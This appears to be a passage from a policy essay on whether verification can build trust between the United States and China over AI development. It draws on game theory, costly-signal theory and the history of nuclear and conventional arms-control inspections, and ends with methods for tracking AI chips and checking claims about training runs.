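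The argument so far assumes that both states like mutual restraint best. If the 4 and the 3 are swapped, so that each state does best by racing while its rival holds back, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Confidence in the rival is no longer enough, because even a state certain of its rival's restraint gets 4 by racing and only 3 by keeping its word. Detection must therefore remove the gain from cheating. If a cheater is caught in time with probability d and then gets 2, cheating yields 4 − 2d on average, so it is no better than restraint only if d is at least 1/2.

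Even then, a state needs some confidence in its rival. At a detection rate of exactly 0.5, it would have to be certain that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. At 0.75, it would have to think its rival at least 50 per cent likely to hold back.

In practice, neither government knows which of these games its rival is playing. Kydd defines trust as the belief that the rival ranks the outcomes in the order shown in the table.

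Jervis gives further reasons why states find restraint harder than hunters do. Leaders who sincerely want peace cannot bind their successors. States also seek control over land and resources abroad to protect what they have, and they face the security dilemma. Governments therefore build regimes for trade far more often than for security, where a mistake can be fatal and nobody knows how much protection is enough. The best-known exception is the Concert of Europe. After Napoleon's defeat, the great powers held back because each expected the others to do the same. They had just fought a long war to stop one country from dominating the continent, and they knew how destructive another would be. The United States and China have had no comparable experience with AI.

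### What a record of compliance teaches

Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival is trustworthy, meaning that it would always keep the agreement. An untrustworthy rival would keep it half the time, when cheating was inconvenient. If the rival complies for two rounds, the government should raise its estimate to 80 per cent, because only a quarter of untrustworthy states would have complied both times.

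If inspections are so strict that even an untrustworthy state complies 95 per cent of the time, about 60 per cent of untrustworthy states would get through ten rounds without a violation. Ten clean rounds therefore raise the estimated probability that a state is trustworthy only to about 63 per cent. Reaching 80 per cent would take about 27 clean rounds, which at one round a year is longer than most politicians' careers.

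Suppose also that an untrustworthy state would start to race as soon as the inspectors left. After ten years of perfect compliance, the government's confidence would still be just below the two-thirds it needs to keep restraining itself without a way to detect cheating, so it would have to keep the inspectors. Strong verification therefore replaces trust more than it creates it. Inspections make the agreement safe by deterring cheating, but this means that even an untrustworthy state would comply, so compliance doesn't show which states can be trusted.

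Inspection is still useful. Jervis values it because it relieves immediate worries and warns of trouble, which lets two nervous states start cooperating. He adds that even perfect inspection could not guarantee that a rival would never develop aggressive aims later. The example suggests only that a government should not expect a well-inspected agreement to make the inspectors unnecessary.

States can learn more about each other by making some promises that are easy to break. Jervis, following the economist Thomas Schelling, recommends dividing one large bargain into many small ones, so that each side can see whether the other has cooperated and loses little if it has not. Washington and Beijing could put tight checks on the largest training runs and leave minor promises nearly unchecked, such as a promise to report failed safety tests. If one side later found by chance that the other had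 been reporting honestly, it would learn more from that than from several years of inspecting data centres. Small bargains can expose a careless or impulsive cheat, but a patient one would keep every small promise until it had a chance to break a large one.

### Whether contact changes what states want

The calculation above assumes that a rival's trustworthiness is fixed and that the other side gradually learns what it is. Another tradition holds that states can become trustworthy by dealing with each other.

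In 1957 the political scientist Karl Deutsch and his colleagues described "security communities", groups of people so closely connected that they are sure they will settle their disputes without fighting. Some had merged into one country, as the American states did, but Adler and Barnett are mainly interested in those whose members kept separate governments. Deutsch thought that trade, migration, tourism and other exchanges gradually gave people a sense of belonging together. He tried to measure this by counting the exchanges, which Adler and Barnett consider too crude because it ignores what the exchanges mean to the people involved.

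In an account from 1998, a common threat, a new technology or some other change first gives states a reason to coordinate. Because they do not yet trust each other, they set up organisations to check that everyone keeps to the agreement. Officials meet in these organisations, explain how they see the world and sometimes change their minds about what their country needs. Powerful states help by offering protection or an attractive model to follow. Trust and a shared identity then reinforce each other until, in a mature community, members hardly plan for war with each other.

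Suppose that, in the earlier example with tight inspections, an untrustworthy rival has a 5 per cent chance in each round of becoming trustworthy through contact. Ten clean rounds then raise the estimated probability that the rival is trustworthy to about 79 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if rivals never change. If a trustworthy rival also has a 5 per cent chance of becoming untrustworthy in each round, the estimate reaches only about 57 per cent. The argument over whether inspections create trust is therefore largely about whether the contact they bring changes people, and in which direction.

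Trade, contact and a shared identity may not be enough to build trust or keep the peace. Jervis points out that economic ties did not prevent the First World War, and that the United States was Japan's most important trading partner before the Second. Adler and Barnett themselves quote the political scientist Stephen Walt, who thinks loyalties change too quickly for peace to rest on a shared identity and that quarrels within families are often especially bitter. Adler and Barnett also accept that contact can create enemies. It is hard to tell whether trade and travel build trust, because countries that already trust each other do more of both.

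The theory fits the United States and China poorly in one respect. Its clearest successes are among liberal democracies, where shared ideas about law and tolerance may help people in different countries feel they belong together. Adler and Barnett think other shared projects could have the same effect, and suggest that a common commitment to economic development might do so in Southeast Asia. The United States and China share a fear of AI that nobody controls, which could be enough to begin the process Adler and Barnett describe, though it is much less than a common way of life.

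Wheeler puts more weight on individual leaders. According to Carina van de Wetering's review of his book *Trusting Enemies*, leaders can form a bond when each comes to see the other as a human being and takes the other's interests seriously. It helps if they can first sense whether the other means to attack or is merely afraid. She also points out that they may misread each other. Jervis gives the example of British leaders between the wars, who knew that fear could make a peaceful country look aggressive and so treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances whom they could satisfy.

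Trust between leaders can also end when one of them leaves office. Any confidence Trump and Xi gained from their 2026 meetings will help their successors little unless officials in both governments come to share it. Wheeler hopes for much more than trust between two presidents. In a 2007 paper, *Trust-Building in Nuclear Worlds*, he asked whether states could ever trust each other enough to abolish nuclear weapons.

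### Signs that trust has grown

Governments often announce that they trust each other, so what they spend money on and prepare for is better evidence than what they say. Adler and Barnett look for states that leave each other out of their worst-case military plans, stop fortifying their common border, share intelligence and buy weapons on the assumption that the other will help to defend them. Another sign is that the organisations set up to monitor an agreement become less important, or close, while cooperation continues. Adler and Barnett's example is France, which left NATO's integrated command in the 1960s and insisted on keeping its own nuclear weapons. Its allies did not see this as a threat to their survival, though several of them worried a great deal about a possible Iraqi or Iranian bomb.

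For AI, comparable signs of trust would include less frequent inspections and military planners no longer assuming that the rival has a secret training site. Beijing might also let its companies depend on American chips, which it discouraged them from doing in early 2026.

Each of these signs of trust could have another explanation. A government may stop preparing for the worst because it has run out of money, or because it is confident that it is far ahead. The most convincing evidence of trust would be a government taking a risk that it could easily have avoided and had no other obvious reason to take.

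### Concessions made without a treaty

If each side is waiting for the other to prove itself, one of them can go first. In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a low-risk way to do this, called graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction (GRIT). According to Harvard University's Belfer Center, each step was to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security.

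A 1987 article on peace initiatives in the Clinton St. Quarterly lists Osgood's rules. A state announces each step before taking it, explains that it is part of a policy of reducing tension, and invites the rival to respond in some way. If the rival responds, the next step can be riskier. The steps should be unpredictable and come from different fields, such as trade, science, law and weapons. The state must also keep going for a considerable time even if the rival does nothing, since a suspicious government will probably dismiss the first concession as a trick but may find later ones harder to dismiss.

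The standard example is from June 1963, when President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Five days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ordered his country to stop producing strategic bombers, and within ten days of the speech the two governments had agreed to set up a hotline. A treaty banning tests in the atmosphere followed that summer.

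It is unclear how much of this Osgood's method explains. The Belfer Center writes that Kennedy was familiar with the book, but the Clinton St. Quarterly reports that his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had not heard of GRIT until the 1980s and that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech. The Cuban missile crisis eight months earlier had also badly frightened both countries, which may have made them unusually willing to respond. Similarly, *Gorbachev and GRIT*, a paper sold by the research organisation RAND, discusses whether arms control in the late 1980s succeeded because of Mikhail Gorbachev's unilateral steps or in spite of them.

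The thaw of 1963 lasted only until the autumn. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, whose study the Clinton St. Quarterly cites, thought the initiatives had worked better than the US government was comfortable with. The Soviet Union began to propose its own steps, West Germany objected, and an election was approaching. Neither superpower had given up much, since the treaty still allowed underground tests.

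Osgood's rules are harder to follow with AI. The Soviet Union could see whether the Americans had stopped testing in the atmosphere, but a paused training run is hard to detect from outside, as is an unreported one. A company could publish details of its safety tests for anyone to read, but it couldn't take them back if Beijing didn't respond. The easiest steps to reverse are therefore often the hardest to observe. Delaying a public release comes closest to being both reversible and observable, though the company could still use the model privately.

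### Signals that a hostile state would not copy

A concession reassures a rival only if a hostile government would have been unwilling to make it. Political scientists call such an action a costly signal. The central result of *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Offensive realists reply that states have to assume the worst about each other whatever signals they receive. Yoder and Haynes (2020) note that there has been little empirical work on the question.

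AI could be an especially hard case. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider what would happen if other governments expected the United States to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way in every field and to go on doing so indefinitely. They doubt that this is technically possible, but fear of it might be enough to make a rival start a preventive war. They ask how the United States could convince others that it would not use such power to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling". They sort costly signals by when the state pays:

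| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | Lost reputation after a public promise |
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | The expense of mobilising troops |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a military base abroad |
| Reducible | Now, but it gets the cost back by keeping its promise | Assets that a third party holds |

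Sunk-cost signals cannot distinguish a restrained American government from an aggressive one here. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States would lose 20 units of value in a preventive war, and that dominating China afterwards would be worth 100 units to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would sacrifice up to 20 units to avoid the war. The aggressive one would sacrifice up to 120, because it also wants to keep its chance to dominate. It would therefore be willing to send any sunk-cost signal that the restrained government would send. This is the reverse of Kydd's condition, because the untrustworthy government is willing to sacrifice more. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

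Tying hands can work if the penalty for breaking the promise is greater than the 100 that domination is worth, because even an aggressive government would then keep its word. China still couldn't tell which kind of government it was dealing with, since both kinds would make the promise. But the promise would reassure China by changing what an aggressive government had reason to do, much as a strict inspection does. Patell and Guest found one exception, in which an aggressive government is so afraid of losing its advantage later that it would rather fight now than make the promise and keep it.

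A penalty that large is hard to find. One reason is what Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. A penalty that matters today may not matter to a country that AI has made far stronger. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if they gained from it, and other countries might no longer be able to punish the United States. A sum of money that seems enormous now could be trivial after rapid economic growth.

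The other reason, which they call the type-shift problem, is that a restrained government can become an aggressive one. A new president may take office, or the prospect of overwhelming power may change the current one. In their model, the rival should refrain from war only if the chance of such a change is no greater than the harm from war divided by the harm from being trampled. If being trampled would be ten times as bad as a war, the rival can accept a risk of up to 10 per cent. That standard is hard to meet because the United States elects a president every four years.

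### How the United States might bind itself

Patell and Guest admit that each of their more practical suggestions is weak alone, but they hope that several together would be stronger. The United States could appoint officials with a record of restraint and keep up regular talks, which might at least reassure a rival that American aims had not changed. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, including a covert one. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Some of these measures could backfire. For example, a new rule for weapons designed with AI's help might lead Beijing to think that such weapons were nearly ready.

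A more radical idea is to put something valuable within reach of another country. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a place it does not control and use them remotely, and its hosts could seize or destroy them if it attacked anyone. This is a reducible cost that never has to end, because the United States could use the chips for as long as it attacked no one. But a country strong enough to overpower its rivals might also be strong enough to take the chips back, although it would have to do both at once. There is also no obvious way to decide how many chips would be enough.

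Two related proposals would build the penalty or the limit into machines. With automatic degradation, evidence of an American first strike would lock or destroy important American assets, for example by cutting the power to military data centres. The nuclear agreement with Iran had a loosely similar provision, under which UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise. Active shields are weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. Someone could try to fool either system with false evidence. A weapon that stops working inside a rival's territory would be easier to trust, because it only has to detect its own location.

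The most ambitious option is what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, a step that makes trampling very difficult or impossible. American developers might build AI systems that lack the abilities needed for trampling, or that refuse to use them even when the government orders them to. But nobody can yet make a model refuse reliably. A system with the guarantee could also help build a successor without it, or make ordinary scientific discoveries that the armed forces later turn into weapons.

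Even a perfect guarantee would not reassure a rival state that could not check it. China would need evidence that the American systems it knew about had the promised limits, and that no others were hidden. Ruling out hidden systems might require China to track much of the computing power in the United States. The strongest form of reassurance therefore depends on the most intrusive verification, so a government cannot use it to avoid inspectors.

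Patell and Guest think that if rivals were sure the United States would gain a decisive advantage and would want to trample them, convincing them otherwise would be difficult, though a large policy effort and technical breakthroughs might make it possible. They think a less extreme case is more realistic. China may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that Washington would use it to trample China. It may also expect to catch up after a few years. Modest measures could then be enough to keep China from choosing war. Patell and Guest say governments should weigh restraint against other strategies, such as keeping the two sides' AI capabilities in balance, but they do not claim that restraint is the best one.

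Their more hopeful case depends on China remaining unsure. If American AI advanced quickly, some of those doubts could disappear within a few months, and measures that might have been enough earlier would no longer suffice. That gives Washington more reason to begin while its rivals still think the danger is remote.

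## What inspection did for trust in earlier agreements

Since the 1980s, rival governments have let each other's inspectors into missile bases, nuclear plants and army exercises, and this record can be used to test whether inspection builds trust. A clean inspection report is weak evidence that a state can be trusted, so the more useful measure is whether its rival hedges less afterwards, meaning that it prepares less for the chance that the other side will cheat or attack.

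### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil competed for influence in South America for most of the twentieth century. By the early 1980s, military governments in both countries had secret programmes to enrich uranium. Enrichment can produce fuel for power stations or, if taken further, material for bombs. No international inspector could visit the enrichment plants, and neither country would join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which both considered unfair.

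In 1977 a US congressman, Paul Findley, suggested that Argentina and Brazil renounce nuclear explosives and inspect each other's plants. Argentina's foreign ministry liked the idea, but Brazilian officials dismissed it as the view of a private citizen, according to an archival study, *“A verification cotton” between crystals* (2025). Relations then improved for other reasons. In 1979 the two countries settled a bitter dispute over dams on the Paraná River. In 1982 Brazil quietly helped Argentina in its war with Britain over the Falkland Islands, and by 1985 both had civilian presidents.

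Argentina and Brazil were still suspicious of each other in 1985. Documents in the Wilson Center's *Resolving the Dilemma of Nuclear Mistrust* show that Argentina proposed mutual inspections that year and that Brazil would agree only to a working group. A month before the two presidents met that November, a Brazilian military aircraft left its route to fly twice over Argentina's secret enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu. The next year, a Brazilian newspaper revealed shafts in the Amazon that the armed forces had apparently dug for a nuclear test.

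Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín, responded by inviting his Brazilian counterpart, José Sarney, to visit Pilcaniyeu, and Sarney went in July 1987. Sarney later sent an envoy to tell Alfonsín that Brazil had learned to enrich uranium, before announcing it publicly, and in 1988 he showed Alfonsín the Brazilian pilot plant. In September 1990 the next Brazilian president, Fernando Collor, threw a spade of lime into one of the test shafts to mark the end of the bomb programme. Formal inspections came only after that, through the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which the two countries set up in 1991.

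The experts who designed the nuclear inspection system for Argentina and Brazil had expected each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other's plants. They came to worry that any odd finding would immediately become a quarrel between the governments, so the presidents put a joint agency, ABACC, between the two countries. One Brazilian specialist compared it to cotton packed between two crystals. Argentine engineers inspect Brazilian plants and Brazilian engineers inspect Argentine ones, on loan from their normal jobs. They weigh nuclear material, take samples and compare the results with each plant's accounts. *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022) reports 114 inspections in 2020, on a yearly budget of about $5 million.

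Nuclear hedging, or keeping open the option to build a weapon, fell as far in Brazil and Argentina as it has anywhere. Both countries ratified Latin America's ban on nuclear weapons in 1994 and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty later that decade. According to *The Denuclearization of Brazil and Argentina* (2018), nobody at home or abroad was worried by then about a weapons programme in either country.

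### Troop exercises, from Helsinki to Stockholm

An army gathering for an exercise looks much like one gathering for an attack. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 governments from Europe and North America agreed to give three weeks' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. A host could invite foreign observers, but nobody had a right to inspect.

Talks on a stronger agreement opened in Stockholm in 1984 and made no progress for a year and a half. The Soviet Union wanted general declarations, while NATO wanted measures it could check. In January 1986 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to postpone the question of naval activity, which had stalled the talks. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that he sent the head of the Soviet general staff to Stockholm that September to accept inspection from the air. The final document required 42 days' notice of large exercises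 and let any signatory demand an inspection, which the host could not refuse.

The United States used this right in September 1987. Moscow had said that an exercise near Minsk would involve 15,000 men, too few to require observers, but American intelligence suspected there were more. Four US Army officers spent two days touring the area in Soviet jeeps and helicopters. The Los Angeles Times' *Stockholm Accord Permits Each Side to View Maneuvers* (1987) reported that they could not enter the command posts but saw enough to conclude that the Soviets had stated the number honestly. A West German officer at NATO admitted that such visits had taught the alliance little about Warsaw Pact forces. He was more interested in the fact that the Soviet Union had followed the rules without argument.

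Two years later the British government told Parliament that Warsaw Pact exercises had complied with the agreement (Hansard 1989). This compliance did not lead NATO to cut its forces. Deep cuts followed a separate treaty in November 1990, after most of Eastern Europe's communist governments had fallen. Stockholm's main contribution was probably to show that Soviet officers would let foreigners in, at a time when negotiators in Geneva were working out much more intrusive inspections for missiles.

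### The missiles in Europe

From the late 1970s the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile that could hit targets anywhere in Western Europe. NATO responded by stationing American missiles in five European countries. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned both sides' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union first gave each other lists of their missiles and where they kept them. Teams of ten then had 60 days to check the lists at 130 sites in the Soviet Union and its allies and 31 in the United States and Western Europe. Other teams watched the missiles being destroyed and made visits at short notice. According to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the US government's official history, each side could also keep up to 30 inspectors at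 one of the other's factories, where they watched the gates day and night. The American inspectors lived at Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviet inspectors at Magna, Utah.

Inspectors could not easily tell the SS-20 missile, which the INF Treaty banned, from the permitted SS-25, because the two looked almost the same from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so specialists built a detector that told the missiles apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off.

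By May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Both countries were clearly hedging less, though not by as much as one might infer from those numbers. They kept thousands of longer-range weapons, and Richter points out in *Implementing the INF-Treaty* that they only had to remove the nuclear warheads from the missiles, not destroy or even count the warheads.

The right to inspect ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, American intelligence later concluded that Russia had probably begun secret work on a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s. Russia first tested it from a fixed launcher to ranges beyond 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then tested the same missile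 from a mobile launcher at shorter range. Each test looked legal, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile of the banned type.

The United States formally accused Russia in 2014, and Russia denied it. The treaty's dispute commission met twice, in 2016 and 2017, but did not resolve the dispute. In January 2019 Russia offered to display the missile, but the United States replied that nobody could judge a missile's range from a static display. By then the United States had begun research on a missile of its own, and the treaty ended that August.

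If the American account is right, Russia's cheating fits the earlier warning about a state that complies only while inspectors are present. But Russia's government and its relations with NATO had also changed since 1991. Inspectors might have missed the new missile anyway, because they were allowed to visit only listed sites.

### Measuring each other's explosions

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not approve it until 1990, and for much of that time the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The dispute shows that measurements can do little to reassure a government that has already decided not to trust the other side.

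Seismologists estimated the size of a Soviet test from the waves it sent through the Earth, using a formula of the form

m = A + B log q + correction

Here m is the strength of the seismic signal and q is the size of the explosion in kilotons. A and B came from American tests in Nevada and French ones in the Sahara, where hot rock weakens the waves. The rock under the Soviet test sites weakened them much less, so the same bomb produced a stronger signal there. Without the right correction, a legal Soviet test could look illegal. The Americans had already made a similar overestimate when they used the Nevada formula for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska and got 300 kilotons.

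In 1977 an expert panel advising the US Air Force accepted that estimates of the size of Soviet tests needed correcting, but recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid underestimating the tests. In *The Politics of Verification*, van der Vink and Paine (1993) blame this choice for the accusations that followed and describe how officials misused the margin of error. The estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, so 95 per cent of readings for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Officials told Congress that the Soviet Union could therefore test at 300 kilotons and appear to be at 150. The chance of that was less than one in 40, and a 300-kiloton test was just as likely to register above 600.

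In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a Joint Verification Experiment, in which scientists from each side measured one of the other's nuclear tests at the test site. The Americans wanted to show the value of CORRTEX, a method that uses a cable buried about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast it shortens indicates the size of the explosion. At the August test in Nevada, CORRTEX reportedly put the American bomb at 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. Soviet scientists estimated 140 kilotons using seismology, which the Americans had called inadequate. Both results were within the margin of error, and neither government claimed a violation.

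The scientists came away impressed with each other. The Soviet physicist Evgeny Avrorin, quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, remembered an American colleague saying that he could no longer imagine the two countries at war. The governments finished new verification procedures, and in 1990 Washington softened its accusation, saying that "past evidence suggested" some Soviet tests had been too large. The treaty took effect that December.

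Hedging changed much less. The United States continued testing. A government that dislikes an agreement can always ask for better verification, and van der Vink and Paine argue that the Reagan administration had promoted CORRTEX partly to put off a complete ban. CORRTEX could not verify such a ban because it works only at tests the host has announced. Paine worked for an environmental group that campaigned for a complete ban, but a former Pentagon official made much the same argument in 1988.

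### Where trust did not grow, or did not last

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but provides for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, note that defectors, rather than any mechanism in the convention, exposed the programme. In 1992 Russia agreed to exchange visits with Britain and the United States to resolve remaining concerns, but the visits stopped within a few years with many questions unanswered. The case is good evidence that a promise alone is not enough, but weaker evidence about inspection, which nobody tried until the deception was public.

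Inspections in Iraq largely worked, but they did not build trust in its government, and the main inspecting powers went on preparing for the worst. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. UN inspectors destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons and uncovered a nuclear programme much bigger than outsiders had suspected. But Iraq hid its biological weapons programme until 1995 and destroyed some weapons in secret, so it could not later prove that they were gone. Inspectors left in 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes. After the United States and its allies invaded in 2003, they searched for stockpiles and found none.

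North Korea agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium plants at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and two new power reactors. International inspectors stayed at the site and confirmed the freeze for eight years, but both sides were hedging throughout. The Americans fell years behind on the reactors, and the North Koreans started work on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb, which the inspectors at Yongbyon could not see. In 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly pursuing enrichment. The oil deliveries stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon.

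The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let its members fly unarmed aircraft with agreed cameras over each other's territory, and they made more than 1,500 flights. The United States left in 2020, complaining that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia. Russia left the following year. The flights may have reassured smaller countries that had no satellites of their own, but they did not stop relations between the two largest members from getting worse.

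The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces from 2011, looked for a time like a sign of growing trust. It relied on periodic visits, whereas inspectors under the first START treaty had watched missile factories around the clock. Wasil and colleagues suggest that cost and greater trust may both explain the change. The pandemic interrupted the visits in 2020, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. In February 2023, President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. The United States then revoked Russian inspectors' visas.

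Both governments said they would keep to New START's limits, but neither could still check that the other was doing so. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, an official assessment found that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. In September 2025, Putin offered to observe the limits for another year without verification. Trump called this a good idea but did not formally reply, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). A few days later, Russia said it would keep to the limits if the United States did.

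Hours after the treaty expired, the Pentagon announced that the two countries would resume high-level military talks, which had stopped in 2021, according to The Moscow Times (2026). They could talk about avoiding a clash, but neither could inspect the other's weapons, which suggests that an incident channel can outlast a verification agreement. Without inspections, each side must plan its forces around what it fears the other might be building.

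### Whether inspection or politics came first

Governments usually admit inspectors once they have less to hide and less to fear, so inspection and trust would tend to appear together even if inspection had no effect on trust. The order in which they appeared is therefore better evidence of an effect than the fact that they coincided.

In South America, the large political changes came before inspection. The dam agreement, the Falklands war and the return of civilian government all preceded the first presidential visit to a secret plant, and Brazil had turned down or delayed mutual inspection while relations were worse. Brazil had also publicly renounced nuclear explosions before ABACC existed. Sonia Fernández Moreno, one of the agency's directors, told Dunlap that confidence began among engineers and reached national leaders later. ABACC gives more credit to the long political process than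 to its own technical work.

Yet civilian government and a settled border dispute had not stopped the Brazilian air force from flying over Pilcaniyeu, or Argentines from worrying about holes in the Amazon. Alfonsín dealt with Brazil's fear by opening the plant. When opposition parties won power in both countries around 1990, officials feared that the nuclear understanding would collapse, but the new presidents went further than the old ones. By then, visits and regular meetings had given both governments several years of experience with each other's programmes. It would be hard to prove that this experience changed Collor's mind, because he also wanted to open Brazil's economy and improve its standing abroad. Nuclear Engineering International lists democracy, economic reform, confidence-building and the psychology of the leaders as rival explanations, and a single case cannot separate them.

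The Soviet Union's change of policy is easier to date. In 1963 Washington and Moscow had failed to agree even on how many inspections a complete test ban would need. Gorbachev took power in March 1985, and that August he began a 19-month halt in Soviet nuclear tests. In 1986 he let private American scientists set up seismic stations near the Soviet test site, and his government accepted inspections at Stockholm. The missile treaty and the joint experiment followed. The James Martin Center calls the experiment a product of the thaw, and the order of events supports that.

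Inspection still affected later treaties. Harahan describes the INF inspections as a template for them, and the officers who carried out those inspections were ready to inspect tanks in Russia in 1992. Without that experience, the two sides might have spent years negotiating procedures and missed the political opportunity. But the people who ran the inspections wrote much of this history or were sources for it, and they naturally remember their work as important.

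The most informative cases are those with either inspection or political reconciliation, but not both. Iraq and North Korea had inspectors but no political reconciliation, and trust did not grow. Britain and France do not inspect each other's nuclear weapons and do not seem to mind. Inspection is therefore neither enough to create trust nor always necessary for it. Most likely, it helps governments that already want better relations to get past a particular suspicion, and it gives them habits that may survive a change of leader. Inspection can also fail to save an agreement even when both sides are keeping its terms. International inspectors confirmed that Iran was complying with the 2015 nuclear deal, but the United States left it in 2018, partly over missiles and regional conflicts that the deal did not cover.

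### Why the record may not carry over to AI

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on past cooperation to argue that verification could let the two countries agree on more. The history offers some support for this, but AI differs from missiles and uranium in ways that would make inspection harder to arrange and less reassuring.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead in AI. The factory in Utah that the US government opened to Soviet inspectors belonged to a contractor that made missiles for the government. An AI company has competitors at home and millions of other customers, so it has more to lose from admitting foreign inspectors. The engineers who built trust between Argentina and Brazil worked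 for two national commissions, while their counterparts in AI mostly work for rival firms, which may forbid them to discuss the details that would make contact between them useful.

Software is also easy to copy. An inspector who watched a crew destroy an SS-20 knew that there was one fewer, but watching a company delete a model reveals almost nothing, since another copy could exist elsewhere. Fujimoto and Benz add that nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements, such as neutron counts, that experts on both sides accepted. Even so, the dispute over Soviet nuclear tests lasted for years, although both sides agreed on what a kiloton was. No equivalent measurement shows whether an AI system is dangerous.

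AI changes much faster than countries put these agreements into practice. Argentina and Brazil took six years to get from Argentina's 1985 proposal to a working agency, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty took effect 16 years after it was signed. By the time inspectors agreed on what to measure in AI systems, the two countries under inspection might be building a different kind of system.

The United States and China also have no balance in AI that both accept. The Soviet Union could agree to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States because both would finish with none of the banned types. New START set the same ceiling for each country. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants to finish with no AI, and an equal ceiling on computing power would require the United States to give up far more, because it has several times as much. A ceiling proportional to what each has now would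 keep China in second place. Brazil's history suggests how Beijing might see this. In 1985 Brazilian diplomats acknowledged that Argentina was ahead in nuclear technology and resisted mutual inspection. The two countries' presidents began to open their enrichment plants to each other in 1987, the year Brazil announced that it could enrich uranium too. Brazil had other reasons to change its mind, but a country that expects to catch up may prefer to do so before it allows inspection.

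## How claims about AI development can be checked

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development, inspectors could not check a promise to "develop AI safely", because each government could decide for itself what counted as safe. Negotiators would need claims that a measurement could contradict, such as "this cluster only runs existing models" or "no undeclared training run exceeds 10²⁴ FLOP". A cluster is a group of AI chips connected closely enough to work together on one job.

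Even these claims need careful definitions. Negotiators would have to decide whether a cluster still "only runs existing models" if its owner gives one of them two days of extra training. They would also need a rule for a company that stops a run just below the limit and resumes it a month later. And confirming the size of a training run does not show whether limiting it made anyone safer, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

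Baker and colleagues divide the work of checking into four questions:

- Did the declared models and outputs come from the computations that the operator reported?
- Do those models, and the data and code behind them, meet the rules?
- Did the known data centres do anything else?
- Does anyone have a hidden data centre, or a large scattered stock of chips?

A government could answer the first three perfectly and still miss a forbidden project in a building it had never heard of.

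Shih and colleagues describe three complementary approaches to verification, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Inspectors visiting a building fit best under oversight. A mathematical test that an operator's records must pass is closer to proof, and a measuring device wired into a data centre is infrastructure. A practical scheme would need all three. The device produces a record and the test shows whether the record is true, but inspectors still have to check that no cable bypasses the device.

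### Finding and counting the chips

Inspectors could start by looking for data centres or by tracking chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips, because several small data centres can share one training run, while very few factories make the hardware. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to the data-centre rack, and that nobody could build a secret factory for such chips today.

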